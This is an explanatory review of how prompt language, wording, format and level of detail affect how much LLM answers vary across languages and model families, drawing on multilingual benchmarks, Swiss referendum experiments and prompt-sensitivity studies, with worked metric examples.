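# Does the way a request is written change how much AI outputs vary across languages and model families?

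## The same request, written in different ways

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a written request, or prompt. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and other companies each train their own families of these models, and people write to them in many languages. The same request can produce different results when a user writes it in another language or sends it to another company's model. The result also depends on how the user writes the request, which could be a single line or a page of instructions under labelled headings.

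It is less clear how these sources of variation combine. A more careful prompt might narrow the gaps between languages and between models, or it might raise every result by about the same amount.

### From intent to score

Suppose someone at a software company asks for "a competitor analysis for our B2B enterprise clients", meaning large businesses that buy from other businesses. *Dimension-Level Intent Fidelity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Peng, 2026) uses this request to illustrate an easily missed failure, in which the model returns a complete, well-organised analysis aimed at the wrong audience.

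The request begins as an intent, meaning everything the user wants from the output, whether or not the prompt states it. Here the intent might include how senior the readers are, which rivals matter and what decision the analysis should inform. The user then encodes the intent by writing a prompt, which usually leaves much of it out. The model turns the prompt into an output, and a person or another program scores it.

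Language can affect the prompt, the output and the score. A user can write in one language and ask for a reply in another, and the scorer has to read that reply. The choice of model affects what output a prompt produces. The rest of the encoding acts through the prompt, but it can also affect the score directly if the scorer sees the prompt. So a gap between two final scores could have arisen in several places, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

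### Four parts of an encoding

An encoding has four parts: language, wording, format and level of detail. The table starts from the prompt "Write a competitor analysis for our enterprise clients" and changes one part at a time.

| Part | Example of a change | Information in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Language | "Schreibe eine Wettbewerbsanalyse für unsere Großkunden." | Meant to stay the same |
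| Wording | "Prepare an analysis of our competitors for our enterprise clients." | Same |
| Format | "Task: competitor analysis. Audience: our enterprise clients." | Same |
| Stated detail | "… who must choose a supplier this quarter. Compare price and support in two pages." | More |

Adding detail to a prompt gives the model new information, which reformatting alone does not. The two often happen together because a template with an "audience" field prompts the user to name an audience. It is then easy to mistake the effect of the extra information for an effect of the template.

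Format is the easiest part of a request to vary without changing its meaning. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) built a small grammar of prompt formats. Each field in a prompt has a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for text. Their program changes the separators, spacing, capitalization and numbering style but keeps the wording of the labels, so the meaning stays the same.

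Wording takes more judgement. *Brittlebench* (2026), a test of how much small changes to a prompt affect results, counts a change as meaning-preserving if it neither alters the expected answer nor removes information needed to reach it. This rule works well for exam-style questions, but less well for the competitor analysis, because it allows information to be added. A new sentence about the clients would pass, since it removes nothing and there is no single expected answer to alter, yet it might supply information the model lacked. For open-ended requests, the rule also has to forbid adding information.

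*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers a plausible explanation for why the detail in a prompt would affect the differences between models, and not just the quality of the output. An underspecified prompt omits essential requirements, so several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. The researchers drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, one of them giving travel advice, and wrote prompts that stated some requirements and left out others. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. But how often a model met a given requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when the prompt left it out. Defaults also change between versions of a model. One update of OpenAI's GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce skimmable output when the prompt didn't ask for it.

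On this account, a model fills the gaps in a prompt with its own defaults, which differ between models. Stating a requirement replaces the default, so it may make outputs vary less. That benefit would come from the information, so a plain paragraph with the same facts might work as well as a form with eight boxes.

The amount of detail in a prompt can also change how much its wording matters. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten versions of a minimal prompt with ten versions of a prompt that gave clear instructions and listed the permitted answers. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20–30% across the minimal versions and by only 2–3% across the fuller ones. But on some text classification tasks the fuller prompts did worse, and in several cases their results varied more.

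A translator tries to keep the information in a request the same but cannot always do so. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) adapted names, places and idioms where necessary in *PILAPS*, a test of implied meaning in English and Mandarin Chinese, because a literal translation can turn a question about what a speaker implies into one about basic comprehension.

The language of a reply can also suggest where the reader lives. Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in English about infant formula. Replying in English, the model recommended American-market brands such as Similac and Enfamil. Asked to reply in Norwegian, it listed brands for Norway, including Semper and Hipp. Both lists may be right for their readers. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical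 Questions* (2026) finds that researchers disagree about whether answers should vary in this way. Some hold that a medical question has the same correct answer in every language, while others want answers to fit the local setting. A difference between languages is therefore not always an error, and judging whether it is one requires knowing what the user wanted.

### What to score against

Some tasks have a gold answer, which is a correct answer that researchers fix before testing, such as the right option in a multiple-choice question. A program can then mark outputs against it. Cao and colleagues do this for all 1,886 of their items. A competitor analysis has no gold answer because many different texts could meet the request, and which ones do depends on who asked.

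Researchers often use an LLM judge here, a language model that scores the outputs of other models. *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Peng, 2026) uses one to rate, from 1 to 5, goal alignment, which is how well an output serves the user's likely intent. A 5 means the audience, purpose, depth and format all fit. A 3 means the model completed the task but went in the wrong direction, for example by writing a literary essay for someone who needed help with a decision. When the prompt was a single short line, the judge had to infer the intent from context, so it scored those outputs partly against its own guess.

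A gold-standard intent reference, a full record of what the user wants, would remove the need to guess. Someone would write it before any of the test prompts and separately from them. For the competitor analysis, it would list the readers, the rivals, the decision at stake and the preferred length. Evaluators would then check outputs from both short and long prompts against the same list.

Some evidence suggests that evaluators judge AI responses differently when they know the user's situation. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gave evaluators invented facts about the person asking, such as that someone asking whether coffee is healthy has high blood pressure. Agreement among evaluators rose by 3 to 10 percentage points, and some comparisons between models reversed. Language models wrote these facts, so they only loosely represent real users' intents, although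 human checkers found about 90% of the answer sets realistic.

Without an independent record of the intent, it is hard to tell whether a prompt conveys that intent better or just contains more information. Peng acknowledges that the fuller prompts in the goal-alignment experiment may have done better partly because they specified more.

### Measuring the differences

Let $y_{m,l,e}$ be the average score of model $m$ in language $l$ under encoding $e$, where $e$ now covers only wording, format and detail, because language has its own index. With $L$ languages, the cross-language spread of one model is the standard deviation

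$$s_{\text{lang}}(m,e)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(y_{m,l,e}-\bar{y}_{m,e}\right)^2}$$

where $\bar{y}_{m,e}$ is that model's average over the languages. With $M$ models, the cross-model spread within one language is

$$s_{\text{model}}(l,e)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(y_{m,l,e}-\bar{y}_{l,e}\right)^2}$$

where $\bar{y}_{l,e}$ is the average over the models. A cruder measure is the range, the highest score minus the lowest. Sclar and colleagues use the range across formats, and it can only grow as one tries more of them. Standard deviations have their own weakness in this field: many studies cover two or three languages, and three numbers pin down a standard deviation rather poorly.

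Models often give different outputs when a user repeats the same prompt, so neither measure should be compared with zero. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends comparing an effect with the variation from repeating the prompt, and with the variation from a harmless paraphrase that changes about as many words.

Scores can also match while the answers differ. Consistency looks at the answers themselves. It is the share of $N$ questions that get the same answer $a$ in every language:

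$$C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[a_{i,1}=a_{i,2}=\dots=a_{i,L}\right]$$

The bracketed term is 1 if all the answers agree and 0 otherwise. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) calls this hard consistency, and defines a soft version that averages agreement over pairs of languages. Soft consistency can be much higher than hard consistency. On questions about Singapore in *MMA-ASIA* (2025), answers in English matched those in Chinese, Tamil or Malay 55–64% of the time, but no model gave the same answer in all four languages more than 45% of the time. Hard consistency figures are comparable only when they cover the same number of languages.

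Consistency does not measure whether the answers are right. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) asked models to vote on 48 Swiss referenda in four national languages and found consistency ranging from 50% for Mistral's model to 98% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A model that always voted No would reach 100%, and xAI's Grok 4.20 came close to always voting No in German, doing so on 45 of the 48 referenda.

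Someone choosing between models may care only about their order. Kendall's tau, as *SPENCE* (2026) sets it out, compares two rankings of $n$ items pair by pair:

$$\tau=\frac{n_c-n_d}{\frac{1}{2}n(n-1)}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and $n_d$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. With three models there are three pairs, so reversing one pair lowers tau from 1 to 0.33.

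Rankings can exaggerate small effects. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the typical model's overall score changed by 0.034 between prompt variants, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. Some models still shifted by as many as seven places because scores in the middle of the ranking were so close.

### An invented example

The scores below are invented. Two models, P and Q, each answer the competitor-analysis request in English and German, once from a short prompt and once from a detailed one in each language. A judge scores each answer from 1 to 5.

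| Prompt | Model | English | German | Gap between languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | P | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Short | Q | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Detailed | P | 4.6 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Detailed | Q | 4.2 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

The detailed prompt improves the average from 3.6 to 4.2 but doesn't make the results more alike. The gap between languages stays at 0.4 for each model, as does the gap between models in each language. (The standard deviation of two values is their range divided by √2, so it is 0.28 in each case, before and after.)

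Scores can vary more across languages even as the average improves. Peng (2026), in *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer*, compared one-sentence prompts with hand-written ones covering eight aspects of the task (the 5W3H scheme) in Chinese, English and Japanese. With the hand-written prompts, the average score rose from 4.46 to 4.68 out of 5, but the standard deviation across languages also rose for all three models, from 0.18 to 0.29 for Claude. Other structured prompts in the same experiment brought the spread close to zero, but their average scores were above 4.9, which left little room for scores to differ.

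A small spread in outputs doesn't necessarily mean the outputs are good, because two models can give similar responses that are both written for the wrong audience. *Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* (2026) reports artificially low variance between models for plain, unstructured prompts.

### The question as an interaction

Statisticians speak of an interaction when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. The question here is whether the effect of language, or of model, depends on the encoding. For one model and two languages, the interaction is the gap under the detailed prompt minus the gap under the short one:

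$$I=\left(y_{\text{EN, detailed}}-y_{\text{DE, detailed}}\right)-\left(y_{\text{EN, short}}-y_{\text{DE, short}}\right)$$

In the invented table, $I$ is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 for both models. If the detailed prompt had raised the German scores to 4.5 and 4.1, the gap between languages would have shrunk to 0.1 and the interaction would have been −0.3. The gap between the models would still have been 0.4, so an encoding can narrow one kind of spread without changing the other. The same calculation applies to models if P and Q replace the two languages. Computing $I$ requires all four cells, and an experiment that changes only the language or only the prompt supplies two of them.

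Averaging across models can completely hide an interaction between language and model, such as the one Cao and colleagues found. Four models from English-language developers fell from 66.1% correct in English to 56.3% in Chinese, while four from Chinese developers rose from 67.4% to 70.7%. When they pooled all eight models, they found no statistically significant effect of language. They treat the pattern as descriptive because a model's origin can't be separated from the other characteristics of its family.

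An interaction also need not make a gap smaller or larger, because it can turn the gap around. If English leads by 0.4 under one prompt and German by 0.4 under the other, $I$ is large and the spread has not changed. Nguyen and colleagues found a reversal of this sort in the length of replies:

| Language of the prompt | Reply in English | Reply in Norwegian |
|---|---|---|
| English | 428 words | 204 words |
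| Norwegian | 268 words | 345 words |

English replies were 224 words longer than Norwegian ones after an English prompt, but 76 words shorter after a Norwegian prompt. Only the prompts that wanted a reply in the other language explicitly said which language to reply in, and those two groups had the shortest replies. This small added detail could in principle account for the whole interaction between prompt language and reply language.

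## How far answers differ across languages and model families

The simplest way to measure these differences is to ask several models the same questions in several languages, keep the prompt layout fixed and count how often the answers agree. Swiss voting information is unusually good material for this because the government publishes it in German, French, Italian and Romansh.

### Swiss votes in four languages

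Before each federal vote, Swiss citizens receive an official booklet about the proposals. Barmettler gave nine models the title, date and short summary of each proposal from the booklets for 48 votes from 2021 to 2026, and told them to answer only yes or no. The translations are official, so the comparison doesn't depend on machine translation. Each model answered each language version once, at its least random setting.

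Eight models gave enough answers to compare. The table shows how often each gave the same answer in every language and how often it answered yes.

| Model | Same answer in every language | Yes, German | Yes, French | Yes, Italian | Yes, Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 97.9% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 93.8% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus (Alibaba) | 83.3% | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
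| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 83.3% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2% | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Command A (Cohere) | 77.1% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 58.3% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

Across languages, some models switched from yes to no about as often as from no to yes, so their yes rates hardly moved. Command A's answers conflicted on 11 of the 48 votes, yet it answered yes to half the proposals in both German and French. Llama shifted in one direction, answering yes to nearly every proposal in Italian. For each pair of languages, Barmettler compared the number of switches in each direction. The imbalance was statistically significant only for Llama, in the three pairs that include Italian, and for Mistral, in four pairs.

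These shifts don't look like adaptation to local opinion. French-speaking and German-speaking cantons often vote differently, but the models' French and German answers did not tend to differ on the proposals that divided the cantons (correlation −0.23, p = 0.11). With 48 votes, the test had only a 55% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, so it can't rule out a weak effect.

Refusals make these figures harder to interpret. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is missing from the table because it refused 98% of the brief German prompts. For the other models, Barmettler dropped refusals and checked whether the remaining answers agreed. Mistral refused 42% of the Romansh prompts, or about 20 votes, so on those votes only its remaining answers had to match. By this rule, Mistral's answers matched on 24 votes. If the rule also required an answer in Romansh, the number could be anywhere from 4 to 24. Mistral's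 82% yes rate in Romansh rests on only about 28 answers and would fall to about 48% if every refusal counted as a no. Some of these refusals may be long answers, since Barmettler put ambiguous and multi-paragraph replies in the same category.

GPT-5.4's figure may instead be high because the model recognised the votes and recalled their results, which would produce the same answer in any language. The title and date stayed in German in all four versions, so every prompt contained the same clue to which vote it was about. The results of most of these votes were also public before the model's release, and its German answers matched the actual result 47 times out of 48. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on votes that took place after a model's release, but the samples were small, with eight such votes each for Command A and Llama. Barmettler also argues that memorisation would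 have made answers consistent, which Mistral's and Llama's were not. This is reasonable evidence about those two models, but it doesn't rule out memorisation in GPT-5.4.

### Agreement between models

The same votes show how much models differ within one language. In German, Grok answered yes to 3 of the 48 proposals and Llama to 31, so they disagreed on at least 28. GPT-5.4 answered yes to 23, so it disagreed with Grok on at least 20. GPT-5.4's answers conflicted across languages on only one proposal. Changing the model could therefore matter far more to a GPT-5.4 user than changing the language, while both could matter to a Mistral user.

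Other models agreed closely with each other. The two that best matched the actual results in German matched 47 and 46 votes, so they gave the same answer at least 45 times.

Barmettler also gave 66 models a German questionnaire from a Swiss voting-advice service, and here the model families looked much more alike. Average agreement between the leading models of 19 families was 92.3%, compared with 88.6% between politicians of the same party. These are not percentages of identical answers, however. The questionnaire has four options, which Barmettler coded as 100 for yes, 75 for rather yes, 25 for rather no and 0 for no. If two respondents give answers $a_i$ and $b_i$ to question $i$, their agreement over $N$ questions is

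$$A=100\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{(a_i-b_i)^2}{100^2}\right)$$

The 92.3% indicates that the models lean the same way on most questions, but it is little evidence of how often their answers are identical. For example, if one model answered "yes" whenever another answered "rather yes", and "no" whenever the other answered "rather no", they would score 93.75 without ever giving the same answer.

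Models from different companies also tend to fail on the same questions. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,610 questions about everyday situations in 51 countries and regions, in 14 languages. It tested 15 configurations of models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba that were available in August 2025. The average configuration got about 32% right. If the configurations had succeeded and failed independently, fewer than 1% of the questions would have been solved by ten or more configurations. The actual share was 18%, and 55% of the questions were solved by four or fewer.

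Part of this overlap comes from the design, because several configurations were the same model with different settings, and the question writers tried to make a question harder if at least two of three older models could answer it. The counts also don't show whether two models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer. This matters to anyone who uses one model to check another, because a shared mistake would look like confirmation.

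### Exam questions in many languages

With only four languages, one odd result can dominate. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUBENCH*, extended 12 existing test sets to 61 languages, mostly by having GPT-4o translate them from English. If a question translated badly or depended on local culture in any language, they removed it from every language, so the questions stayed the same across languages.

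GPT-4o's soft consistency, the average agreement over pairs of languages, was 90.3% on easy science questions, 68.4% on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and 42.5% on a harder version of MMLU. These figures are not comparable with the Swiss ones, which measure hard consistency. Agreement with English was usually higher than agreement between other languages. On a test of factual recall, for example, agreement with English was 74.7%, while the average over all pairs was 66.2%.

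Much of this pattern follows from accuracy. When each question has one right answer, a model that gets a share $a_1$ right in one language and $a_2$ in another must agree with itself at least

$$a_1+a_2-1$$

of the time, because two correct answers always match. GPT-4o averaged 93.6% on the easy science questions, which guarantees average agreement of about 87%. The actual figure was only three points higher.

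The minimum agreement between languages is higher for newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports an average accuracy of 94.0% across 42 languages on Global MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU. The average pair of languages must therefore agree on at least 88% of questions. This minimum doesn't apply to all 42 languages together, because the model could miss different questions in each. The model also averaged 93.0% on MILU, which tests culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English.

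These averages don't show how far the weaker languages trail English. If the model scored 97% in 39 languages and 55% in the other three, the average would still be 94.0%. The 42 languages range from French and German to Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, and Anthropic acknowledges that output quality varies by language. The system card reports only the averages, so readers can't calculate the gap for each group of languages.

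Han and colleagues report more detailed figures for older models. On MMLU, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored an average of 2.3 points lower in other languages than in English. The difference was 10.8 points on HellaSwag, where models choose the most plausible continuation of a short text. GPT-4o's scores dropped notably in Tagalog and Burmese, and they also dropped in German and Chinese, which have plenty of training text. The larger open models in the study scored better overall but did not consistently have smaller gaps between English and other languages.

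### Consistency without accuracy

A model can give consistent answers across languages without being accurate. One of Han and colleagues' exam-question tests asks whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Google's small Gemma 3 1B got 32.7% right, about the same as guessing, but its answers agreed across languages 86.2% of the time, probably because it chose the same option almost every time. GPT-4o got 69.8% right, but its answers agreed only 74.6% of the time.

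Dividing consistency by accuracy doesn't solve this. Han and colleagues use this ratio to compare pairs of languages within a model, which is reasonable if accuracy is well above chance. But when calculated from the two models' averages, the ratio is 2.6 for Gemma and 1.1 for GPT-4o, which makes Gemma look better even though it is guessing.

Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, use a better method. They want to know whether a new way of prompting makes answers more consistent than its gain in accuracy would explain. They sort pairs of answers to the same question in two languages into three groups: both right, one right and both wrong. They then ask how consistent the new method would be if agreement within each group, $s$, had stayed as it was under the old method:

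$$E=\sum_{s}P_{\text{old}}(\text{agree}\mid s)\,P_{\text{new}}(s)$$

Some invented numbers show how this works.

| Group | Agreement within the group, old method | Share of pairs, old method | Share of pairs, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 100% | 50% | 65% |
| One right | 0% | 20% | 15% |
| Both wrong | 20% | 30% | 20% |

The old method's consistency is 50 + 0 + 6 = 56%. With the new method's accuracy and the old rates of agreement, consistency would be 65 + 0 + 4 = 69%. If the researchers observe 72%, then higher accuracy accounts for 13 of the 16 points of improvement, and something else must explain the other 3.

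Diskind and colleagues' most extensive method, which works through a question in many languages and takes a majority vote, was 6 points more consistent than its accuracy predicted. Letting the model choose one language to work in made it 4.3 points more consistent than predicted. In a multiple-choice test, these extra points could come only from pairs of wrong answers, since two right answers always match and a right answer never matches a wrong one. But this study used free-text answers and an LLM judge to decide whether they matched, so agreement can also vary among pairs with one or two right answers, partly because the judge makes errors.

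### Why a fact can go missing in one language

The same experiments suggest that a model has often learned a fact that it fails to produce. Diskind and colleagues asked a question in one language and told the model to translate it into another, answer it there and translate the answer back. They used two test sets. CLIKE contains general facts that Wikipedia covers in all 13 languages tested, while ECLeKTic contains facts with a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages. Working through English raised accuracy by 12 points on CLIKE and 9 on ECLeKTic. When the model first considered where the fact came from and then chose a language, accuracy rose by 16 points on CLIKE and 15 on ECLeKTic.

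Extra reasoning alone would also help, so a control test had models reason in the language of the question, which gained 7 and 6 points. A further test on CLIKE compared 13 attempts in the original language with one attempt in each of the 13 languages. At least one attempt was right for 76.1% of questions using only the original language and 86.3% using all 13. For questions in Chinese, the figures were 63.6% and 80.1%. Thirteen attempts will produce some lucky guesses in both conditions, so the difference is good evidence that some facts are easier to reach through another language.

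The reasons for these differences are less clear, though the text a model learns from is one likely cause. Han and colleagues trained six small models on English and Chinese, keeping the total amount of text constant. For some models, they replaced part of the text with English passages paired with their Chinese translations. When 90% of the text was English, including a small amount of paired text raised performance in Chinese to the level of a model trained on equal amounts of both languages. Knowledge from English text apparently transfers less readily without such pairs.

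Inconsistent reasoning may be another cause. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, had Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models translate 1,000 English maths problems into other languages. They then rewarded each model for answers that were common across its attempts in all the languages, without indicating which were correct. The 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on separate problems changed as follows.

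| Language | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| English | 84.2% | 88.4% |
| German | 61.6% | 89.2% |
| Russian | 44.0% | 88.4% |
| Swahili | 40.4% | 49.6% |
| Telugu | 21.8% | 44.6% |

The gap between Russian and English disappeared even though the training supplied no correct answers. Elhady and colleagues conclude that such gaps are not due only to missing knowledge. Large gaps remained in Swahili and Telugu, which they attribute to the model's weak command of those languages. But some of the original scores are odd. In Spanish, the 7-billion-parameter model started at 40.2%, while a model less than a quarter its size started at 48.8%. Something besides mathematical ability probably lowered the larger model's score, perhaps the way it presented its final answers to the automatic marker, and the training may have fixed that too.

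### When answers should differ

Researchers dispute whether medical answers should match across languages at all, partly because treatment guidelines differ between countries. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* gives the example of osteoporosis. American guidelines combine bone density with a fracture-risk calculator that uses about 10 variables, while those in German-speaking countries use a tool with about 50 more variables. A doctor who asks in German may therefore need a different answer from one who asks in English.

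Most multilingual medical tests use translated questions but keep the original gold answers, so an answer that suits local practice can lose marks. In one case the paper describes, a chatbot for women in India gave dietary advice suited to India, and a benchmark marked it down because the advice did not match a list of fish sold in the United States.

The people who would build or use such systems disagree about whether answers should stay the same across languages or adapt to the culture. The paper surveyed 348 of these professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States. Anthropologists favoured adaptation. Medical professionals and language technology researchers were divided, although the American medical respondents leaned slightly towards adaptation. The survey measured only professional opinion. The paper found no studies testing which approach leads to better outcomes for users,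 and no benchmark that separates questions with a universal answer from those with a local one.

Adapting to the language is also a crude way of adapting to the user. A doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Mexico and a patient in Buenos Aires could all ask in Spanish. In the osteoporosis case, naming the country in the prompt would help more. The answer could then follow that country's guidelines whatever language the user writes in, and consistency across languages would again be a sensible goal.

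CulturALL shows that translating questions into English can lower accuracy when the country is unstated. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, answered 44.48% of the questions correctly in their original languages and 36.40% in English translation. Lin and colleagues describe the English result as "8.08% lower", but the difference is 8.08 percentage points, or a relative fall of 18%. They attribute it to the loss of some cultural context in translation.

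The test's design makes this plausible. Question writers had to leave out explicit hints, so a model had to infer the country from the vocabulary, institutions and language. Translating a question into English removes some of those clues, even if every sentence is translated correctly, so the 8 points measure more than the model's ability in each language. Naming the country in the English version would help separate that ability from the effect of the missing clues. Lin and colleagues made the comparison with only one configuration, and the language of the prompt may also have changed which web pages the model found.

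Open-ended replies raise the same problem in a milder form. In *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, Baluta (2026) ran 12 prompts on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, three times each in six European languages. French replies averaged 266 words and German ones 205, but these counts exaggerate the difference in detail because German often uses one compound word where French uses several. A more informative difference appeared with a prompt containing a reference that could be read in two ways. In Spanish the model picked one reading without saying so, while in German it declined to choose in all three runs. Baluta connects this with German habits of explicit clarification, but that remains a suggestion because each prompt had only three replies per language and one person both translated the prompts and assessed the replies. Which response is better depends on whether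 the user would have wanted the model to ask, which is unclear from the prompt.

### With only one encoding

When every prompt follows the same format, a gap between languages or models might appear only with that format. In MuBench, the format differed between models. On most tests, GPT-4o received instructions in the language of the question and wrote out its answer. The open models received no instructions. Instead, Han and colleagues turned each option into a complete sentence and took the one the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. On MMLU, GPT-4o averaged 70.0% and Google's Gemma 3 27B averaged 36.5%. Some of that 33.5-point gap may come from these different methods, but how much can't be determined from the scores.

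Most of these studies change the language of the instructions together with the language of the question. Separating the effects of the two languages would require an experiment that changes each one independently.

Barmettler varied the amount of detail in the prompt. The models received each booklet in three versions: a brief summary, a longer version with factual background, and the full text, including the arguments on both sides. Each model gave the same answer to all three versions on 81–96% of votes. But the figures for consistency across languages come only from the brief version, so they can't show whether a more detailed prompt makes answers agree more across languages.

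More detailed prompts sometimes widened the gap in refusal rates between languages. Grok refused the brief prompts at almost the same rate in French and German, under 9% in both. It refused 50–73% of the longer versions in French and 22–27% in German.

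## How far formatting and wording move results within one language

Other researchers use a single language, nearly always English, and change the layout or wording of the prompt. If every version has the same meaning and each question has a known correct answer, a change in accuracy must come from the layout or wording, the scoring, or chance. Estimates of the effect range from almost nothing to more than 70 percentage points. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers scored the answers and how badly they corrupted the text.

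### FormatSpread

Sclar and colleagues wrote a program called FormatSpread to estimate a model's spread, the difference between its highest and lowest accuracy across prompt formats. Trying hundreds of formats on every question would take too much computation, so the program tries one format on a small batch of questions, updates its estimate of that format's accuracy, and uses the estimates to choose which format to try next. It uses half of the model's answers to search for the best format and half to search for the worst. With 320 formats and 51,200 answers in total, this came within 1 point of the true spread, compared with 4 points when the answers were divided equally among the formats.

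Across 53 classification tasks, each tested with 10 random formats, the median spread was 7.5 points. The largest spread was 76 points, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models and extra worked examples in the prompt did not remove the effect.

Models also differed in which formats worked best. When one format beat another with LLaMA-2-7B, it did so with LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Comparing models on a single format is therefore unfair, since that format may suit one of them better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points, changing the format put the other ahead by at least 2 points 14% of the time.

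The spread also depended on how answers were scored. The 7.5-point median comes from taking whichever permitted answer the model rated most probable. When Sclar and colleagues instead checked whether the model's written answer began with the correct one, the median spread was between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Under some formats, models often wrote nothing that counted as a valid answer.

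The two methods can rank formats in opposite order. In a stereotype classification task, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83% when the researchers compared probabilities, but lowered it from 61% to 33% when they checked written answers. Both results appear to come from the same small LLaMA-2 model, so it is hard to say which format the model handled better.

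*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews several other studies from that period that found similar instability. In one study of 20 models and 39 tasks, rewording the instructions changed how the models ranked.

### Brittlebench

The October 2026 version of *Brittlebench* covers newer models and many more kinds of change. The researchers, most of them at Meta, took six multiple-choice tests and altered each question in 15 ways:

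- **Word-level changes:** typos, missing common words, stray spaces, and words split or run together.
- **Padding:** five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the text.
- **Added text:** a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- **Paraphrases:** GPT-4o replaces words, changes the syntax or rewrites the question freely.

Some of these changes are heavier than they sound. The default typo setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typo.

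The researchers checked whether questions kept their meaning after the four riskiest changes: typos, missing words, split words and joined words. GPT-5 compared 2,400 altered questions with the originals and found that five had lost crucial information, so 99.8% passed. Three experts checked a smaller sample, and their judgements matched GPT-5's 94% of the time. The failures involved phrases such as "greater than", where slight damage can change the logic. Because the judges saw the original beside each altered question, the check tests whether the information is still there, but not how easily a reader could recover it from the altered version alone.

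The researchers then split the variation in a model's results into two parts. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers version $j$ of question $i$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_i\left(\mathbb{E}_j[Y_{ij}]\right)}_{\text{item difficulty}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\left[\operatorname{Var}_j(Y_{ij})\right]}_{\text{prompt sensitivity}}$$

Item difficulty is large if the model gets some questions right in almost every version and others wrong in almost every version. Prompt sensitivity is the average variance within a question. If the model gets a share $q_i$ of a question's versions right, the variance for that question is $q_i(1-q_i)$, which is 0 if the result never changes and peaks at 0.25 if half the versions are right. The brittleness score is prompt sensitivity divided by the total variance.

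Because the score is a share, it also depends on how many questions the model consistently gets wrong. Here are two invented models, each tested on 100 questions:

| | Model R | Model S |
|---|---|---|
| Right in every version | 90 questions | 50 questions |
| Wrong in every version | 0 | 40 |
| Right in half the versions | 10 | 10 |
| Prompt sensitivity | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Item difficulty | 0.0225 | 0.2225 |
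| Brittleness score | 53% | 10% |

Both models change their answers on the same number of questions, but the score makes the more accurate one look five times as brittle. Guessing also raises the score, because a guess can easily change from one version of a question to the next.

Prompt sensitivity made up about half the variance for most open-weight models, which anyone can download, and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. It made up over half on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers suggest that many models now have similar levels of knowledge on these tests and differ mainly in robustness. Guessing could be another reason on GPQA. A brittleness score of 50% means that prompt sensitivity accounts for half the variance, not that half of a model's accuracy depends on wording.

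The drops in accuracy are easier to interpret. The table shows the loss, in percentage points, from the most harmful change in each group.

| Model | Accuracy on clean questions | Word-level | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
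| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

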